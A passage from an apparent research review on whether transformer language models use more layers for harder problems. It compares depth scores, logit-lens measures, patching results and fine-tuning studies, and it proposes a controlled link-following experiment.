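If four layers have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0. Increasing the last importance from 1 to 3 raises the score to 2.33. Doubling all four leaves it at 2.0, so the score detects a shift of work to later layers but not a proportional increase across all layers.

Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for 20 random examples at each level of two datasets. MATH has five difficulty levels, and MQuAKE contains factual questions with two to four hops. On both datasets, the score stayed about the same across levels in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in three Qwen 3 models. They conclude that the models use a fixed amount of computation on every problem and don't build up answers from intermediate results.

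A second test pointed the same way. It replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state and checked whether the answer changed. If Llama 3.1 8B worked through a sum step by step, the numbers for later steps should matter until later layers. Instead, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network. This is evidence against the model fetching each number only at the step that uses it, but the model could still fetch all the numbers early and then combine them over several layers at the final token.

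The depth score has a similar limitation. It measures only effects on later tokens, but the researchers had already found that late layers mostly affect the current prediction. If extra layers helped choose the answer at the token where the model gives it, the score could miss them.

The expected change may also be small. If importance is spread evenly over the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model, the score is 20.5. If harder questions extended that spread to layer 42, the score would rise to 21.5. Random variation among 20 examples could easily hide that difference.

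### What the hop labels count

MQuAKE's hop labels may not describe what a model does. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the intermediate answers inside GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They copied a state from the question into a different prompt for describing something, then checked which person or place the model named. They used only questions where the model got the full question and every supporting fact right.

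On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer became readable before the first intermediate answer, the opposite of what we would expect if the model solved the hops in order. On average, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2, at the last token of the question, and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6, at the name the question starts from. In GPT-J, the first intermediate answer came first, at layer 5.4, and the final answer followed at layer 9.5. Neither model showed a reversal on two-hop questions.

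Some of Llama's early answers could be guesses from the wording, since a question that asks for a continent has few possible answers. Either way, the model does not necessarily answer a four-hop question by doing four lookups in a row.

Models also fail many of these questions. Of the 840 four-hop questions that Liu, Liu and colleagues sorted for Llama 3 8B, the model answered 275 correctly along with all the supporting facts. For another 397, it got every supporting fact right but the final answer wrong. The random examples used for the depth score presumably include such failures, and there is no reason to expect a model to use more layers for hops it never completes.

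*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that the ability to answer two-step questions develops late. Models in its tests scored at least 99.1 per cent when recalling a birth year stated in the prompt. On a two-step version of the question, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent, even without background text. None of the designs tested made two-step answers reliable. A flat depth score on such questions may mean that a model lacks the skill, rather than that it uses depth in a fixed way.

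### Models trained only on arithmetic

Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems to find out whether the architecture or the training causes fixed depth. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers at different depths, so a skill learned in early layers is also available in later ones. Both models had 244 million parameters. They trained each one with and without requiring it to predict the question text.

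All four models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT than in the standard transformer, and training either design to predict only the answer strengthened it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that questions are mostly unpredictable, so learning to predict them uses layers that could otherwise help compute the answer. Answer-only training also raised accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, from 36 to 63 per cent for MoEUT and from 41 to 48 per cent for the standard transformer.

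These runs provide only limited evidence that ordinary transformers can use more depth for later steps. The researchers judged depth by inspecting four examples by eye, and all the models got one of them wrong.

Fine-tuning an existing model changed less. After 10,000 steps of arithmetic training, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to rely more on its later layers. In individual examples, however, the change appeared only at the last one or two tokens before the answer, and Csordás and colleagues call it superficial. That may be too dismissive, because those tokens are where a model would most need extra layers to finish a calculation.

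### Comparing whole benchmarks

Hu and colleagues compared effective depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024, three benchmarks of increasing difficulty. They used the layer where the cosine between update and stream turns positive, along with two logit-lens markers: the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the top five tokens begin to overlap with the final five. They conclude that effective depth is largely the same on all three benchmarks.

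The cosine measure isn't completely flat, however. These are the layers where the sign changes in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, counting from zero:

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| 7B | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 |

Of the twelve models in the study, seven showed the change later on AIME than on HellaSwag, and five showed it at the same layer. The average difference was 1.75 layers. Difficulty is a doubtful explanation, because moving from school maths (GSM8K) to competition maths (AIME) had no consistent effect, and in all four models in the table the change came latest on GSM8K. The change may simply come later on mathematical text than on everyday prose.

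The lens measures gave no clear trend either. From HellaSwag to AIME, the KL measure rose in six models, stayed the same in three and fell in the three largest. It also placed the effective depth of one 28-layer model at layer 1 on GSM8K, but at layers 20 and 24 on the other benchmarks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

They also found that models trained to write long chains of thought had no greater effective depth than the models they came from. A harder problem can lead to a longer answer instead of more computation per token. If a model writes out every step of an AIME solution, each token may need no more depth than a token in a school maths answer.

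### Family stories with two to ten hops

Curth and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. They generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten hops, with no distracting facts. Every story ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the answer is one of 14 single-token relations, so the model has to compute it in a single forward pass. They tested models with roughly 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

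At the last token of the story, the logit lens gave high probability to family relations from about two-thirds of the way through the layers in every model. In most of the smaller models, this probability and the accuracy of the top prediction began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In some larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, they began to rise several layers earlier for easier stories.

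This is the best sign of adaptive depth in the pretrained models, but a high probability for family words means only that the model is predicting the right type of answer. The final layers can also make the prediction worse. Phi-4-Reasoning reached about 50 per cent accuracy on ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but fell to 10 per cent at the last layer, where it often predicted a fill-in blank instead of an answer. Curth and colleagues think its training on a particular chat format may be partly responsible.

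The second method, causal patching, traces how information moves between tokens. It works in four steps:

1. Run a story and save every state.
2. Change one relation, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changes too.
3. Run the changed story, but restore one saved state at one token and layer.
4. Measure how far the original answer recovers.

The recovery score compares the original answer's lead over the new one in each run. If "brother" leads "uncle" by 3 in the original story, trails by 2 in the changed one, and leads by 1.75 after the restoration, the score is (1.75 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.75. A high score at the changed word means its information has not yet moved on, and a high score at the last token means the information has arrived there.

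In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. It also began to reach the last token earlier, but this second effect disappeared in stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generally use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer.

Length and difficulty are hard to separate because the main patching test starts from stories that contain only brothers and sisters. Adding another brother lengthens the text but usually leaves the answer unchanged. The earlier movement could be due to the extra sentences, without any increase in the number of steps that depend on one another.

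### What fine-tuning changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, replacing names with labels such as "Person1" so that the models couldn't memorise families. One version applied LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weights, only to attention. The other updated every weight.

Both the fully fine-tuned and the LoRA models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on. After full fine-tuning, the right answer appeared in the logit lens at later layers for harder stories, especially in the larger models. After LoRA, it appeared at similar layers regardless of the number of hops. In the patching tests, both versions started combining information earlier and finished later when the chain was longer, and the fully fine-tuned models used much more of their depth than the LoRA models.

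But after full fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL could no longer model ordinary language. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.2 to over 1,000, whereas with LoRA it stayed at about 14.5. The LoRA models also handled stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the fully fine-tuned models got worse at these lengths. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its layers for ten hops has none left for longer stories. They also think a general language model has to reserve some layers for other jobs, such as assembling words from tokens.

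Both kinds of fine-tuned model began combining relations before reaching the question, passing partial results from one name to the next. Some of the extra work for a ten-hop story therefore happens at earlier tokens, where a measurement at the last token can't detect it.

### What happens to the updates

The same study tests update size most directly. In the pretrained models, relative update size differed little between hop counts, and not consistently. Updates were slightly larger for longer chains in some middle and late layers when averaged over all the tokens in a story, but not at the final token, where the model has to produce the answer.

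The small increase in the average may come from story length rather than harder computation. In a model with massive activations, the first token has a relative update size close to zero throughout the middle layers. Suppose every other token has a relative size of 0.20. The average is then 0.190 for a story of 20 tokens and 0.198 for one of 80, because the first token makes up a smaller share of the longer story. This would produce larger averages for longer stories and no difference at the final token, which is what Curth and colleagues found. Recomputing the average without the first token would show how much of the increase remains.

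In pretrained models, the cosine between update and stream also did not vary consistently with chain length. In most families, where there was a difference, the cosine was closer to zero for shorter chains, the opposite of what we would expect if harder stories required more new material. In pretrained GPT-2 and Pythia, it was sometimes closer to zero for longer chains.

After fine-tuning, the cosine was markedly lower for longer chains in nearly all the GPT-2 and Pythia models, under both kinds of training. Curth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models do more new computation on harder stories. They report no such clear separation between hop counts for relative size.

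| Models | Does the lens find answers earlier on easier stories? | Do longer chains use more layers to combine information? | Does the cosine separate hop counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | In some larger models | Generally | Inconsistently |
| LoRA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fully fine-tuned | Yes | Yes, with the most layers | Yes |

The cosine result is promising, but it may reflect only a small change in the input to later layers. For an update with a relative size of 0.15, lowering the cosine from 0.3 to 0.1 increases the rotation only from 7.8 to 8.4 degrees. A lower cosine also doesn't necessarily mean new material, because a negative cosine can reflect erasure. In the LoRA models, the cosine separates hop counts even though answers appear in the lens at the same depth for all of them.

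### Why the studies disagree

Averaging over tokens explains part of the disagreement. If five tokens in a 100-token answer each use eight extra layers, the average rises by only 0.4 layers. Hu and colleagues average their measures over all answer tokens, and Curth and colleagues believe this hid differences that appear in their own single-token answers. Gahtan and colleagues average a text's states before comparing layers, so their version of effective depth is even less suited to finding one hard token.

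Difficulty labels are another cause. HellaSwag and AIME differ in subject, vocabulary and format as well as difficulty, and MATH levels describe how hard problems are for people rather than for models. The comparisons of state norms and prediction-based effort measures across benchmarks have the same weakness. Family stories are better controlled, but stories with more hops are also longer, and many of the extra hops are sibling links that don't affect the answer.

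The models also differed in training, and those that adapted most clearly had trained only on arithmetic or had lost their general language ability during fine-tuning. Both findings are compatible with Csordás and colleagues' results for large general models, which may have learned to do many tasks in a fixed order. But the findings show that transformers don't have to work in a fixed order.

A model can use more layers than a task requires. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares transformers of different depths trained on the same artificial data. The deeper ones spread the same computation over all their layers, although models below a minimum depth made worse predictions. A model that spreads both an easy problem and a hard one over 40 layers would have the same depth score for both, even if the easy problem needed two layers and the hard one needed ten.

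### An experiment to settle it

A better test would change the number of steps and leave almost everything else the same. Each prompt could list 16 links between letters in random order, such as "K leads to D, B leads to K", and end with an instruction to start at one letter and follow either one link or eight. The easy and hard versions would differ only in that number. Each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the states for the list would be identical in both versions, and any difference would have to begin at the number. The experimenter would balance the prompts so that every letter is the answer equally often for each number of steps.

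The experiment would have four parts:

1. Train models with 2 to 32 layers from scratch, and find the smallest depth that solves each number of steps. This measures the depth requirement directly, whether the models follow links one by one or learn a shortcut.
2. In the deeper models, replace one layer's update at the final token with its average over other prompts, and record whether the answer changes. Do this for every layer.
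3. Measure relative size, cosine and rotation at the same token and layers, using only correct answers with similar output entropy.
4. Repeat the second and third parts on a large pretrained model, before and after light fine-tuning that preserves its general language ability.

If replacing certain late layers ruined eight-link answers but not one-link answers, the model would be using extra layers for the harder problem. Relative size would show this if those layers also made larger updates on eight-link prompts, but not if their updates stayed the same size. The cosine and the rotation could be tested the same way.

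If the same layers mattered equally for both kinds of prompt, the model would be using a fixed depth, and the update sizes should be equal too. Larger updates on the harder prompts would then be misleading, perhaps caused by the word "eight" itself. Swapping the meanings of the two number words in a second set of models would show whether the larger updates came from the word or from the difficulty of the task.
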